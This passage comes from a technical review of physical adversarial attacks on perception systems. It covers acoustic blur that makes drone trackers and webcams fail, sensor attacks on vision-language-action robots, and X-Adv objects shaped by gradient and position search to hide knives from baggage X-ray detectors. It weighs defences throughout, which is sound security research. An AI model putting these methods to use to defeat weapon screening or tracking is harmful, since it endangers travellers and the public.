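The physical tests gave a similar overall figure. The tracker switched targets in 79.1% of the 110 trials, and either switched or lost its target in 95.5%. But in 100 of the trials, the drone stood on a raised platform and ran one of the five trackers on an attached computer. Only ten trials took place in flight, with the drone hovering at about 5 m and running the manufacturer's own tracker. The attack switched the target in six of those and made the drone lose it in two.

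The flight trials are the most realistic, since Li and colleagues did not know how the manufacturer's tracker worked. These trials show that the attack can succeed on a commercial drone, but with only ten of them, the true switch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The physical results also include no runs without sound, so they don't show how often these trackers would have failed anyway.

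All ten flights used a device attached to the gimbal, as in the study's main threat model. The attacker gets physical access to the drone, for example by posing as a maintenance technician, and attaches a sound source and a motion sensor. The attacker must also own an identical gimbal, track the drone and both people in real time, and have no bystanders nearby. The 95.5% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who has met these demanding conditions. Someone with that much access could sabotage the drone in simpler ways, although a drone that follows the wrong person while flying normally might arouse less suspicion than one that crashes.

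### Attacking the drone without touching it

In a relaxed version of the threat model, the attacker does not touch the drone. A speaker sends the sound through the air, and a camera, rather than an attached sensor, measures the gimbal's motion. Li and colleagues tested this in 50 of the bench trials. The tracker switched targets in 84% of them, compared with 78% for the attached device, and switched or lost its target in 96%, compared with 98%.

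Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need physical access, but their test supports this only with the speaker about 10 cm from the gimbal, where it produced about 110 decibels. In open air, sound from a small source weakens by 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so the same speaker would produce about 70 decibels at 10 m, a hundredth of the sound pressure. Li and colleagues cite earlier acoustic attacks at up to 7.6 m and suggest that long-range emitters or lasers could reach beyond 100 m, but they did not try either on a drone or attack a flying drone from a distance.

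### Protecting the tracker

Besides limiting the gimbal's speed and checking the motion sensor against the picture, Li and colleagues discuss several other defences, including a higher frame rate, which their simulations suggest helps. At 60 frames a second, the same gimbal movement shifts the view half as far between frames. In the earlier example, Anna would be 0.6 m from her predicted position and Ben 0.9 m, so the tracker would choose correctly.

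Software that compensates for camera movement also reduced the attack's success, partly because the tracker sometimes lost its target instead of switching to another. Losing the target is probably safer than following a stranger when a drone is filming its owner, but when it is following a suspect, either result lets the suspect escape. The software also needs computing power that a small drone may not have, and UCMCTrack's results show that it doesn't stop the attack.

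Some existing alarm systems use a physical model of the vehicle to predict a motion sensor's readings. Li and colleagues consider them unsuitable for gimbals because friction and complex control software make a gimbal's motion hard to predict. A drone that detects an attack could hover or land.

### Simulated ghosting in trackers with memory

Newer trackers combine detection and matching in one network. For each person, the network summarises how they look and move in a list of numbers called a track query, which it passes on to the next frame. Bouzidi and colleagues tested whether acoustic blur could corrupt these queries. They simulated the double edges, or "ghosting", of an oscillating stabiliser in two public collections of street and crowd videos, rather than playing sound.

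They looked for blur that makes a person's track query as different as possible from the one in the previous frame. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines detection and tracking, five trackers lost 6 to 14 points on one collection and 5 to 19 on the other. The tracker with the largest loss still found most of the people it had found before, but it was much worse at linking them between frames. The detection part of its score fell only from 41 to 34, while the linking part fell from 76 to 40.

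Tracking errors can continue after the blur ends. In one example, the tracker still had not recovered the original identities 15 frames after the attack. A detector that handles each frame separately would recover as soon as the picture was sharp again.

A real attacker would have trouble reproducing these results. The calculation requires full access to the tracker and the video frame, and it takes about three seconds per frame on a fast graphics card. At 30 frames a second, about 90 more frames would pass before the sound could start. The search starts from the weakest blur, so part of the improvement over its 100 steps may come from stronger blur rather than a better pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the attack on real hardware.

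### Robots that act on what they see

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl", and output a robot's movements. A blurred image could therefore lead directly to a wrong movement.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe *Phantom Menace* as the first systematic study of physical sensor attacks on such robots. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. One of the camera attacks is the blur from Poltergeist, at three strengths. They tested four models on simulated tasks, then tried attacks on a real robot arm that picks up and places blocks. They report that all the models were vulnerable, to a degree that depended on the task, the attack and the model.

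Blur from false sideways acceleration is more plausible on a workbench than on a road because objects are closer to the camera. In the earlier Poltergeist example, the false acceleration smeared an object 10 m away by only a tenth of a pixel. At 50 cm, the smear would be about two pixels. The robot's camera still needs a stabiliser that responds to false readings, but a simulation can add the blur even if the real camera has no such stabiliser.

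Lu and colleagues also trained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked data. They report that this adversarial training made the models more robust to sensor attacks without making them worse at ordinary tasks.

Most other recent work on these robots does not involve sound. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists dozens of attacks, including printed instructions that a robot reads and obeys, and hidden flaws planted during training. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) uses light. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and extreme lighting to a driving model's input in 1,996 scenarios. They found that the consistency of the model's written reasoning was a good indicator of whether its planned path was reliable.

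*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence that might also help against acoustic attacks. It checks the camera image against the robot's own measurement of its arm position. The evaluation covers printed-style patches and a fake second arm in the image, but not blur. A similar check could compare a wrist camera's apparent movement with the positions of the arm's joints, without relying on an inertial sensor.

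### A webcam without a stabiliser

All the attacks so far need a stabiliser or a motorised gimbal. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sound could also disturb an ordinary webcam by shaking its parts. The work comes mainly from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. The webcam has no stabiliser, but its autofocus lens is light and free to move, which the researchers think makes it sensitive to vibration.

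The researchers displayed 100 photographs on a monitor, one at a time, and filmed each for three seconds while a speaker played a steady tone. They repeated this at various low frequencies up to 200 Hz and without sound, then ran YOLO11, a recent detector, on the videos. In two frequency bands, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence fell by more than 7%. At most other frequencies, confidence hardly changed. They show examples of missed, mislabelled and invented objects, but don't report how many of each occurred.

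The effect is much smaller than those in the stabiliser experiments, and it is hard to interpret because the detection rate is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, not the share of real objects that the detector found. If the detector marks eight objects with high confidence and two with low confidence, the rate is 80%. If vibration then makes the two weak detections disappear, the rate rises to 100% even though the detector misses two more objects. A confident false detection would also raise the rate.

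The bigger problem is that the researchers fixed the camera rigidly to the speaker, which could then shake it directly instead of through the air. Low-frequency sound could in principle carry further than ultrasound, because it bends around obstacles and air absorbs less of it. But it still weakens as it spreads out, and it exerts little net force on small objects. At 100 Hz, the wavelength is 3.4 m, so the pressures on the front and back of a webcam are almost equal and nearly cancel. The researchers describe the attack as long-range but did not test it at any distance.

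Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues also state that adversarial training is ineffective here because the attack distorts the picture before the camera digitises it. They did not test this, and the argument is weak because a detector receives only pixels, so its makers can train it on shaken pictures whatever caused the shaking. Lu and colleagues trained robot models on simulated sensor attacks and report that it helped. Their result does not cover YOLO11 or low-frequency vibration, so it is unclear how well such training would work for the webcam.

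### Fixed surveillance cameras

None of these studies tested an installed surveillance camera. The webcam experiment comes closest because its camera was stationary and had no stabiliser. But the mount and housing of a camera on a wall or pole determine how it vibrates, and the sound has to reach it through the air. Such a camera also usually films things much further away than a computer monitor, which reduces the blur from sideways shaking but not from rotation or a loose lens moving out of focus.

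A fixed camera removes some of the obstacles to attacking a car or drone. Because it doesn't move, there is no Doppler shift, and an attacker could aim and tune the sound for as long as nobody intervened. If the camera has a stabiliser, for instance because wind shakes its pole, the attacks on phones become more relevant. A fixed camera also helps the defender, because the background in its picture should stay still. If the whole picture shifts or blurs on a calm day, software can raise an alarm without a motion sensor.

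## Adversarial objects in baggage X-rays, 2019 to 2023

An attacker has to get light or sound to a camera to disturb it, but baggage screening offers a more direct route because passengers pack their own bags. Two studies tested X-ray detectors on bags containing objects meant to cause errors. In 2019, researchers at Durham University in England used harmless objects that resemble firearms. In 2023, a team based mainly in China used objects with computer-generated shapes designed to make a detector miss or mislabel a knife in the same bag.

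### Harmless objects shaped like firearms

*Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2019) tested whether detectors can tell a weapon from an object with a similar outline. The researchers packed L-shaped brackets into bags of ordinary belongings. These brackets look like a firearm or part of one from some angles. The test set had 200 scans of bags with brackets and 200 of bags with real weapons. The researchers counted a false alarm if a detector marked any weapon in a bag that held a bracket but no weapon.

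They trained three detector designs on two collections of scans. Dbf3 contains cabin baggage that the researchers packed themselves, and SIXray10 contains bags from metro stations. The two collections came from different manufacturers' scanners, and the bracket test used a third manufacturer's. These are the results for the larger version of each detector:

| Detector | Training scans | Weapons found, same collection | Weapons found, third scanner | False alarms, same collection | False alarms, bags with brackets |
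|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dbf3 | 99.9% | 81.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | Dbf3 | 100% | 80.0% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| RetinaNet | Dbf3 | 91.7% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIXray10 | 100% | 63.5% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | SIXray10 | 99.7% | 70.5% | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| RetinaNet | SIXray10 | 83.2% | 40.5% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

Gaus and colleagues emphasise that the false-alarm rate can be as low as 5%, but the detector with that rate found only 40.5% of the real weapons. A detector that marks few objects will rarely mark a bracket. Faster R-CNN trained on Dbf3, which had the best overall accuracy, raised false alarms on 23 of the 200 bracket bags and missed 38 of the 200 real weapons.

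The brackets cannot explain those misses, because the brackets and the missed weapons were in different bags. Something else made the weapons harder to find, most likely the unfamiliar scanner, which may also have caused some of the false alarms. Scans from the third machine of bags with neither a weapon nor a bracket would have helped separate the scanner's effect from the brackets', but the researchers report none. They do show examples of the detectors drawing weapon boxes around the brackets, so the resemblance caused at least some of the false alarms.

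A look-alike and an optimised adversarial object exploit different weaknesses. The bracket works because it resembles a weapon, so a person might also mistake it for one, though the study did not test human screeners. Choosing it requires no knowledge of the detector, and it causes a false alarm, which is less dangerous than a missed detection. An optimised object need not resemble anything. An attacker uses a particular detector to calculate a shape that will disrupt the detection of another object.

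### Moving a detector to another scanner

The same study includes a much more encouraging result about unfamiliar scanners. Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on one of the two large collections and tested them on the other. Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 85 when trained on Dbf3 and tested on SIXray10, and 91 in the other direction. The 91 was slightly better than the average of 88 for a detector both trained and tested on Dbf3, for the same two labels, firearms and knives. RetinaNet lost about five points when trained on SIXray10 and tested on Dbf3.

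These scores are hard to reconcile with the weapons missed on the third scanner. One possible explanation is that the new scanner lowered every confidence score, in which case mAP could stay high while the number of detections above a fixed threshold fell sharply. The researchers report no mAP for the third scanner, so this is unconfirmed. The weapons and bags also differed.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, used EDS, a public collection of scans of ten kinds of everyday object from three machines. According to Cani and colleagues, the scans differ in colour, depth and texture because of the machines' specifications and wear. Heidari and colleagues took detectors trained on one machine and tested them on another, in all six combinations. The average mAP was 40.2, and the average precision for knives was only 16.5.

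They then added unlabelled scans from the new machine to the detector's training, with a method in which one copy of the network learns from another copy's predictions. With the same underlying network, the average rose to 56.4 and the score for knives to 41.4. The gain suggests that much of the weakness came from the change of scanner, although the method also trains the detector more thoroughly in general. The study gives no scores for detectors tested on their own scanner, so the full drop caused by changing scanners is unknown.

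The 2019 result therefore does not hold for every detector and item. Firearms have a distinctive outline, which probably helps a detector recognise them in another manufacturer's images. A change of scanner can also help an attacker by weakening the detector before any attack.

### Using a detector to shape an object

Liu and colleagues presented X-Adv at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023. They describe it as the first study of physical adversarial attacks on X-ray detection of prohibited items.

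Printed patterns do not show up under X-rays, so an attacker has to disturb the detector with an object's shape. Altering a digital picture requires calculating how each pixel affects the detector's error, but designing an object also requires knowing how changes in its shape alter the pixels. This is hard to work out because manufacturers keep their image processing secret and a passenger cannot repeatedly send a bag through the checkpoint to test different shapes.

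Liu and colleagues therefore built a simple mathematical stand-in for the scanner. They scanned samples of known thickness and fitted the curve

g(d) = a · exp(−b · d) + q

Here d is the thickness of material along the ray, and g is one component of the pixel's false colour, such as its brightness. The constants a, b and q depend on the material. The exponential comes from the attenuation law. For one material, the curve accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the two colour components that changed with thickness.

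The formula is useful because it is differentiable, which means that the computer can calculate how fast g changes as d changes. It can then link the object's shape to the error L of a surrogate detector through the chain rule:

∂L/∂v = Σ (∂L/∂g) · (∂g/∂d) · (∂d/∂v)

In this formula, v is the position of a point on the object's surface, and the sum covers all the pixels that the point affects. From right to left, the terms describe how moving the point changes the thickness, how the thickness changes the pixel, and how the pixel changes the detector's error.

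With invented constants of a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the pixel has a value of 0.585 at a thickness of 1 unit and 0.562 at 1.1 units, so the extra material darkens it by about 0.024. If the surrogate's error rises by 5 for every unit of darkening at that pixel, the change adds about 0.12 to the error. The computer makes many such small changes, each in the direction that raises the error. Another term penalises differences in how far neighbouring points move, which keeps the shape smooth enough to manufacture.

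The simulated scans are least reliable where objects overlap. The software adds the object to a stored scan by multiplying the object's pixel values by the scan's. This would be exact for raw X-ray intensities at a single energy, but not for the false colours in the stored scans.

### Why position matters

A detector's output for each candidate box depends partly on the pixels around the box, so the same object can disturb detection strongly in one place and hardly at all in another. Liu and colleagues rule out simply covering the prohibited item because that would be ordinary concealment, and because it would be unreliable when nobody can be sure which angle the scanner will image the bag from.

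The gradient method that shapes the object cannot choose its position, because the search treats positions as a list of separate options. The researchers used reinforcement learning instead, in which software tries options and learns from the results. A small network π takes the scan I of the bag and gives every candidate position a probability. The software picks a position C, measures a reward G and changes the network in the direction

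G · ∇ log π(C | I)

The reward is the surrogate detector's error plus a bonus for varied positions. A high reward makes the chosen position more likely next time. If three positions start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 4, the third will be chosen increasingly often over many trials.

This procedure assumes a well-informed attacker. The network needs a scan of the packed bag from a suitable machine, which someone preparing a real bag would rarely have. The search also assumes that the scanner will later image the bag from the same direction. In the digital tests, the software designed each set of objects for a batch of ten scans and then measured the set's success on those same scans.

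### Results on stored scans

The digital experiments used two public collections. *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2020) introduced OPIXray, which has 8,885 scans and covers five kinds of blade. Software inserted the blades into scans of real bags, as it does in images used to train airport screeners. *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (Tao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced HiXray, a set of real airport scans in which professional inspectors labelled 102,928 items such as laptops, power banks and bottles of water. Most of these items are everyday belongings, so an attack on HiXray is weaker evidence about weapon detection.

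Liu and colleagues attacked four detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general designs. DOAM and LIM add components for X-ray images to such a design. DOAM gives extra weight to edges and to the colours that indicate materials, while LIM suppresses irrelevant detail from surrounding objects. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector. These are the mAP scores on OPIXray:

| Detector | No added objects | Unoptimised objects | X-Adv objects |
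|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |

The middle column shows that extra clutter accounts for only part of the fall. Unoptimised objects lowered DOAM's score by 6 points, while the X-Adv objects lowered it by 51. The X-ray-specific components of DOAM and LIM gave little protection, as both detectors ended up only a few points above SSD.

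The unoptimised objects did not have the benefit of the position search, however, so this comparison combines two advantages. Further tests on DOAM help to separate them:

| Objects in the scan | OPIXray | HiXray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.02 | 63.43 |
| Unoptimised | 67.79 | 54.23 |
| Optimised, fixed positions | 51.64 | 44.68 |
| Optimised, random positions within the search area | 38.11 | 41.98 |
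| Optimised, positions from the search | 23.05 | 38.96 |

Searching for positions instead of fixing them accounts for 29 of the 51 points on OPIXray, more than shape and clutter together, but only 6 of the 24 on HiXray. Liu and colleagues also adapted Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch to X-ray images, as a flat pattern that no real object could reproduce. At fixed positions, the patch lowered DOAM's score on OPIXray to 42.04, a larger drop than the X-Adv objects caused at fixed positions. Much of X-Adv's lead over the patch in the main results therefore comes from the position search.

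On HiXray, scores fell by an average of about 28 points across the four detectors, but the fall varied greatly between items. DOAM's score for laptops hardly changed, from 97.1 to 95.5, while its score for one type of power bank fell from 64.7 to 5.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that a laptop fills so much of the picture that a small adversarial object leaves plenty of evidence untouched. The score for non-metallic lighters, one of the eight labels, was almost zero even before the attack.

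The attack also worked when the target detector differed from the surrogate. Across the 12 pairs of different detectors on OPIXray, the average score under attack was 39, compared with 22 when the attacker knew the target and 71 without an attack. Objects designed on HiXray, whose target items include no knives, still lowered DOAM's score on OPIXray to 29.4. The shapes are therefore unlikely to work only on the scans used to design them.

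But these four detectors are similar. All use a VGG-16 network that started from the same pretrained weights, and in each test they were trained on the same scans. Liu and colleagues' conference slides describe DOAM and LIM as SSD models, so three of the four also share an overall design. A manufacturer's software might resemble them much less. Even among these four, scores depended on which detector was the surrogate. The other three scored 46 to 55 when the objects were designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other three scored 27 to 39 when the objects were designed on LIM.

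### Results with real objects

For the physical tests, Liu and colleagues used a DOAM detector to design 16 objects and had them made. They packed the objects with belongings from staff and students and collected 80 scans with a commercial scanner of a type used at stations and airports. This scanner was a different model from the one that supplied the constants for the mathematical stand-in.

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner but could not use the manufacturer's detection software, which is a trade secret. They instead ran the scans through their own DOAM, LIM and Faster R-CNN detectors, which they had trained on clean scans from the same type of scanner. They describe the result as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. They showed that the objects' effect persists when a real scanner images them, but not that any checkpoint's software would fail.

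The tests included three kinds of placement: positions from the search, small random shifts and rotations from those positions, and random positions anywhere in the suitcase. These are the mAP scores:

| Objects in the bag | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| At chosen positions | 33.16 | 24.67 | 29.46 |
| After small shifts | 50.97 | 57.38 | 51.38 |
| At random positions | 76.17 | 75.57 | 77.26 |

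At the chosen positions, the real objects lowered the three detectors' scores about as much as simulated objects had in the same 80 scans. The simulated objects had reduced the scores to between 27 and 30. The simulation was evidently good enough, even though it simplified overlaps and the scanner had changed. Faster R-CNN's score fell at least as much as DOAM's, although the attacker had designed the objects using DOAM.

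Small shifts removed about a third of the effect on DOAM and nearly half of the effect on Faster R-CNN. At random positions, only about a quarter of the effect remained. This matters because belongings move when someone carries a bag, puts it down and loads it onto a belt. Random placement may better represent an unplanned attempt, and small shifts a careful attempt with some luck. Neither test covers a bag that lands on its side, which would change the outline of every object in it.

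The physical tests also lack a useful control, because Liu and colleagues compared the attacked bags with bags that had no added objects, but not with bags that had unoptimised ones. On OPIXray, unoptimised objects alone lowered the four scores by 6 to 12 points, so much of the 15-to-20-point loss at random positions could come from added clutter, whatever its shape. Clutter is a much less plausible explanation for the losses of 58 points or more at the chosen positions.

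The test used only 80 scans and four kinds of blade, so differences of a few points mean little. A simple success rate from 80 bags would have a margin of error of about 11 points when the true rate is near 50%. The fall from 91 to 33 is far too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap between DOAM and Faster R-CNN after small shifts could be due to chance.

Without an attack, the detectors scored above 90, but on an easier task than OPIXray. They had trained on bags that the same team had packed, with the same kinds of blade. A checkpoint's detector would face much more variety. In a small test, the team placed adversarial objects near prohibited items that the objects were not designed for, and DOAM scored 45.5 instead of 33.2.

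### How many items did the detectors miss?

The main results are all mAP scores, which are weak evidence about misses. The only counts of misses come from a test of DOAM on OPIXray that compares the usual attack with the version that tries to make items vanish into the background.

| Version of the attack | mAP | Items with no correct box at a confidence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 23.05 | 1,274 |
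| Make items vanish | 38.82 | 1,632 |

The vanishing attack left the detector with a higher mAP than the usual attack did, but caused it to miss 358 more items. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual attack creates many false boxes with high confidence, which reduce precision and therefore mAP. The vanishing attack produces fewer boxes of any kind. Ranking the two attacks by mAP would therefore wrongly identify the usual attack as the greater danger to a checkpoint.

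Wei and colleagues list 1,781 items in the OPIXray test scans. If the counts cover all of them, the detector failed to mark 72% of the items correctly under the usual attack and 92% under the vanishing attack. These percentages do not measure how many misses the attacks caused, because Liu and colleagues give no count for clean scans at the same threshold. The usual attack would have added 874 misses if the detector missed 400 items without it, but only 374 if the detector missed 900. The threshold of 0.8 is strict, and a checkpoint using a lower one would mark more of the items.

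The count for the usual attack also includes items whose box has the wrong label. Such a box could still prompt a search, as could a false box elsewhere in the bag. The study does not report, for either version, the share of bags with a prohibited item and no box at all, which would be the most informative number for security.

The paper suggests that the vanishing attack may be more meaningful for security inspection, which seems right, but it tests that attack only on stored scans. The physical results above are for the usual attack and are given only as mAP, so they don't show how many real knives would have passed without an alarm.

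### Retraining the detector

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of making a detector more robust. In the simpler one, data augmentation, they pasted random patches in the false colours of common materials into copies of the training scans, then trained DOAM on equal numbers of clean and altered scans. They did not need to run an attack to make the patches. On OPIXray, the mAP under attack rose from 23.05 to 46.69, and the mAP on clean scans hardly changed, from 74.06 to 73.94.

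The other defence is adversarial training with objects from X-Adv. It raised an SSD detector's mAP under attack from 19.20 to 53.47, and the trained detector scored 73.49 on clean scans. This result is not directly comparable with the one for augmentation, which used a different detector. Augmentation recovered a little under half of the mAP its detector had lost to the attack, and adversarial training recovered about two thirds.

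Adversarial training against a different attack, small pixel changes across the whole scan, did not help an SSD detector resist X-Adv. Its average precision under X-Adv was 20.2 for folding knives and 5.3 for multi-tool knives, compared with 24.1 and 13.4 for the undefended detector. A detector learns to resist the kind of change it saw in training, and faint noise across a scan is very different from the few solid shapes that X-Adv adds.

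Both successful defences also worked on real scans, though less completely. Augmentation raised the score from 33.16 to 51.16, and the adversarially trained detector scored 59.15. That detector's results under attack varied widely around its average. It scored 89.2 for scissors but only 17.5 for utility knives, so a passenger who could choose the item would still have a chance of evading detection.

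These scores may also overstate how well the defence works. The researchers do not report designing new objects against the retrained detectors, although the test objects differed from those in the training scans, which rules out simple memorisation. An attacker whose surrogate model included the same defence might find shapes that it handles badly, as has happened with defences against printed patches. Augmentation is still an attractive first step because it barely reduces accuracy on clean scans and requires no knowledge of the attack except that someone may add small solid objects.

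### Detecting attacked bags with a classifier

Software could try to recognise that someone has tampered with the bag, rather than find the knife despite the attack. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate attacked scans from clean ones. They trained it on objects made with meshAdv, an earlier method of shaping objects, and tested it on objects from X-Adv. This is a fair test of a defence because a checkpoint will rarely have examples of the exact attack it faces.

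In four tests, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 57% to 77%, where guessing would give 50% if half the scans were attacked. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce quite different examples and that the classifier fails to generalise.

Their other measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), suggests a different explanation. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attacked scan higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. In the same four tests, AUC ranged from 0.965 to 0.989. The classifier ranked nearly all attacked scans above nearly all clean ones, so it had learned something that carried over from meshAdv to X-Adv.

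A classifier with a high AUC can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly placed. Suppose clean scans score between 0.01 and 0.10 and scans with X-Adv objects score between 0.20 and 0.45. Every attacked scan scores above every clean one, so the AUC is 1. But with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every scan clean, and its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked scans is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises accuracy to 100%. The four tests fit this pattern, because the classifier with the highest AUC did not have the highest accuracy.

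If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUCs of 0.965 and 0.989 correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 95% at the best threshold. The real scores may not have that shape, but they would have to be distributed very unusually for 57% to be the best accuracy such a classifier could reach.

The original interpretation is partly right, since a threshold that suits one attack and fails on another has not generalised. But the defender would need a new network if the current one had learned nothing useful, whereas if only the threshold is wrong, the defender can reset it using clean scans alone, for example by choosing the value that just 1% of them exceed. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the classifier would then catch about 60% to 80% of attacked bags.

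Even this might be hard to use at a checkpoint. With 10,000 bags a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 100 extra searches, almost certainly with no attack to find. It is also unclear whether the classifier had learned to recognise adversarial shapes or any digitally inserted object, because every attacked scan contained inserted objects and the clean scans contained none. If it responded to any inserted object, it might raise an alarm over ordinary small items in a passenger's bag, or miss a real adversarial object that lacks the marks of digital insertion. A test with unoptimised objects could have partly settled this. Liu and colleagues checked the two retraining defences on real scans, but not the classifier.

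### The XAD dataset

Liu and colleagues published XAD, a collection of 5,587 scans from a commercial machine, so that others could test defences without making adversarial objects themselves. The training part has 4,537 clean scans of bags with scissors, folding knives, straight knives and utility knives. For the test part, the team packed 210 bags and scanned each one five times, once clean and then with one to four adversarial objects, which gave 210 clean scans and 840 attacked ones.

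DOAM, trained only on the clean part, had an mAP of 91.7 on the clean test scans. Its scores for the four levels of attack were 73.0, 50.1, 30.8 and 27.5. The losses again varied by object. At the highest level, the average precision was 53.6 for scissors and 6.0 for utility knives, although both had been above 96 on clean scans.

Scanning the same bag with and without the objects is a good design, because the bag's other contents cannot explain the difference. But the 1,050 test scans show only 210 separate arrangements, so they provide less evidence than scans of 1,050 separate arrangements would. The dataset also has no matching scans with unoptimised objects, so a researcher can use it to measure how well a defence holds up, but not to tell how much of the original loss came from the objects' shape and how much from clutter. Since the training part contains no attacks, anyone who tunes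 a defence on the attacked scans also needs to keep some bags aside for the final test.

XAD and the experiments behind it are still a standard reference. *CRaFT-XDet*, the 2026 paper on a detector for dual-energy scans, cites X-Adv as evidence that X-ray detectors are vulnerable to physical attacks.

### Disclosure and human inspectors

Liu and colleagues shared their results and countermeasures with two companies that provide X-ray inspection services and an organisation that uses such systems at an airport checkpoint. They recommended adversarial training and suggested that the companies run X-Adv against their own detectors, since the companies have full access to the software. The published experiments leave open whether commercial detection software has the same weakness. Such tests could answer this, but the paper reports no results from them.

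They also point out that a passenger would still find it hard to get a prohibited item through because human inspectors help check the luggage, and they advise paying attention to how the checkpoint uses those inspectors. The knife and the added objects remain visible in the image even when the software's answer changes, which supports this advice. But the study included no human inspectors, so it doesn't show how often they would notice either. That depends partly on whether they examine a bag as carefully when the software has marked nothing in it.

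## X-ray detection since 2023: second views, 3D scanners and language models

All four detectors in the X-Adv experiments used single-view scans and were designed in 2021 or earlier. Researchers have since published detectors that use a second view, a 3D scan or a language model. They tested these detectors on ordinary bags, so any claim that the detectors would resist an adversarial object is an inference.

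A short, non-exhaustive search of journals and conferences found no later attack on baggage X-ray detectors, no replication of X-Adv and no new defence tested against it. Papers that cite X-Adv include *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which is about patterns that hide vehicles from ordinary cameras, and *CRaFT-XDet*, which does not try the attack. Cani and colleagues list the X-Adv dataset in their survey of public collections but leave it out of their experiments.

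### Why a second view constrains an attacker

Suppose a scanner takes one picture from above and one from the side. Let x be the position across the belt, y the position along it and z the height. The logarithm of I₀/I at each pixel is then

top(x, y) = ∫ μ dz and side(z, y) = ∫ μ dx

Adding up a line of the top view at a given y gives the total attenuation in that slice of the bag, and adding up the matching line of the side view must give the same total. An object that darkens the top view therefore has to darken the side view by the same total amount, at the same position along the belt. This is only approximately true because real rays fan out from a source. The attacker has to produce both images with one shape in one position.

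Two views still leave an attacker some freedom, because different shapes can produce the same images. For example, suppose a slice through an object is divided into four square cells, two wide and two high, and the upper left and lower right cells are filled with material that has μx = 0.5 straight across each cell. Both views record 0.5 and 0.5, and they would record the same values if the material filled the other two cells instead. A third view along a diagonal would distinguish the two shapes. In one shape, its central ray would cross both filled cells from corner to corner, a path 1.4 times as long as straight across, and record about 1.4. In the other, the ray would cross only empty cells and record 0. Each extra angle further limits the shapes that would produce the images an attacker wants.

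How much a second view helps depends on how the software combines the views. If an object hides a knife in 60% of single-view scans and the outcomes in the two views are independent, software that raises an alarm when either view shows a knife would miss it 36% of the time, because the attack must succeed in both. Software that requires both views to show the knife would miss it 84% of the time, because one success is enough. The first rule is safer but produces more false alarms. The outcomes would not actually be independent, and an attacker who designed the object for both views might beat the first rule more than 36% of the time.

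The closest attack tests used ordinary cameras. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun and colleagues (2023) used patches to attack systems that combine several camera views of a scene. One attack succeeded 73% of the time, and another cut its target's detection performance by 62%. These results are weak evidence about baggage screening, because light doesn't pass through a patch as X-rays pass through luggage, but they do show that combining views is not enough to stop an attack designed for several views.

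### What the second view adds on ordinary bags

LDXray, from *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is the largest public collection of dual-view scans. Its 146,997 image pairs come from real transport hubs, and professional inspectors labelled 353,646 items in them. The labelled items are phones, laptops, tablets, power banks, liquids, lighters and umbrellas, with no guns or knives.

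The researchers' detector, AENet, runs an ordinary detector on the main view and a second one on the side view. When the second detector finds something, AENet uses the shared position along the belt to cut out the matching part of the main view, which a specialist model then labels. Inspectors found the side view too hard to label, so the researchers trained the second detector on shapes that stood out in the image, with labels carried over from the main view.

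Adding AENet to seven existing detectors raised their mAP by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from umbrellas, whose average precision rose by 3 to 25 points. Only 196 of the 88,315 labelled items in the test set are umbrellas. Average precision did not change for nine of the 12 categories, because AENet uses the side view only for the three that the researchers chose as difficult.

AENet always takes its final label from the main view, so if an adversarial object disturbs that view, the specialist model receives the same disturbed pixels. A detection in the side view could still make the system check an item that the first detector missed. This might help against attacks that hide items from the detector, but Tao and colleagues did not test it.

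A second view can also fail to help a model that has not learned to combine it with the first. In *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,594 questions about pairs of scans from LDXray, such as how many partly hidden items a bag contains or which of two items is higher. They tested vision-language models on these questions with and without the side view. Adding the side view changed the accuracy of three general-purpose models by +2.2, +0.9 and −0.8 points, and made the boxes drawn by all three less accurate.

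Training on dual-view examples made the side view helpful. It then added 1.5 to 5.1 points of accuracy, raising the researchers' own model from 62.1% to 65.4%. The gain is modest, given that they designed the questions to need both views, and it suggests that having a scanner with a second view does little by itself to protect a checkpoint. The study includes no adversarial objects.
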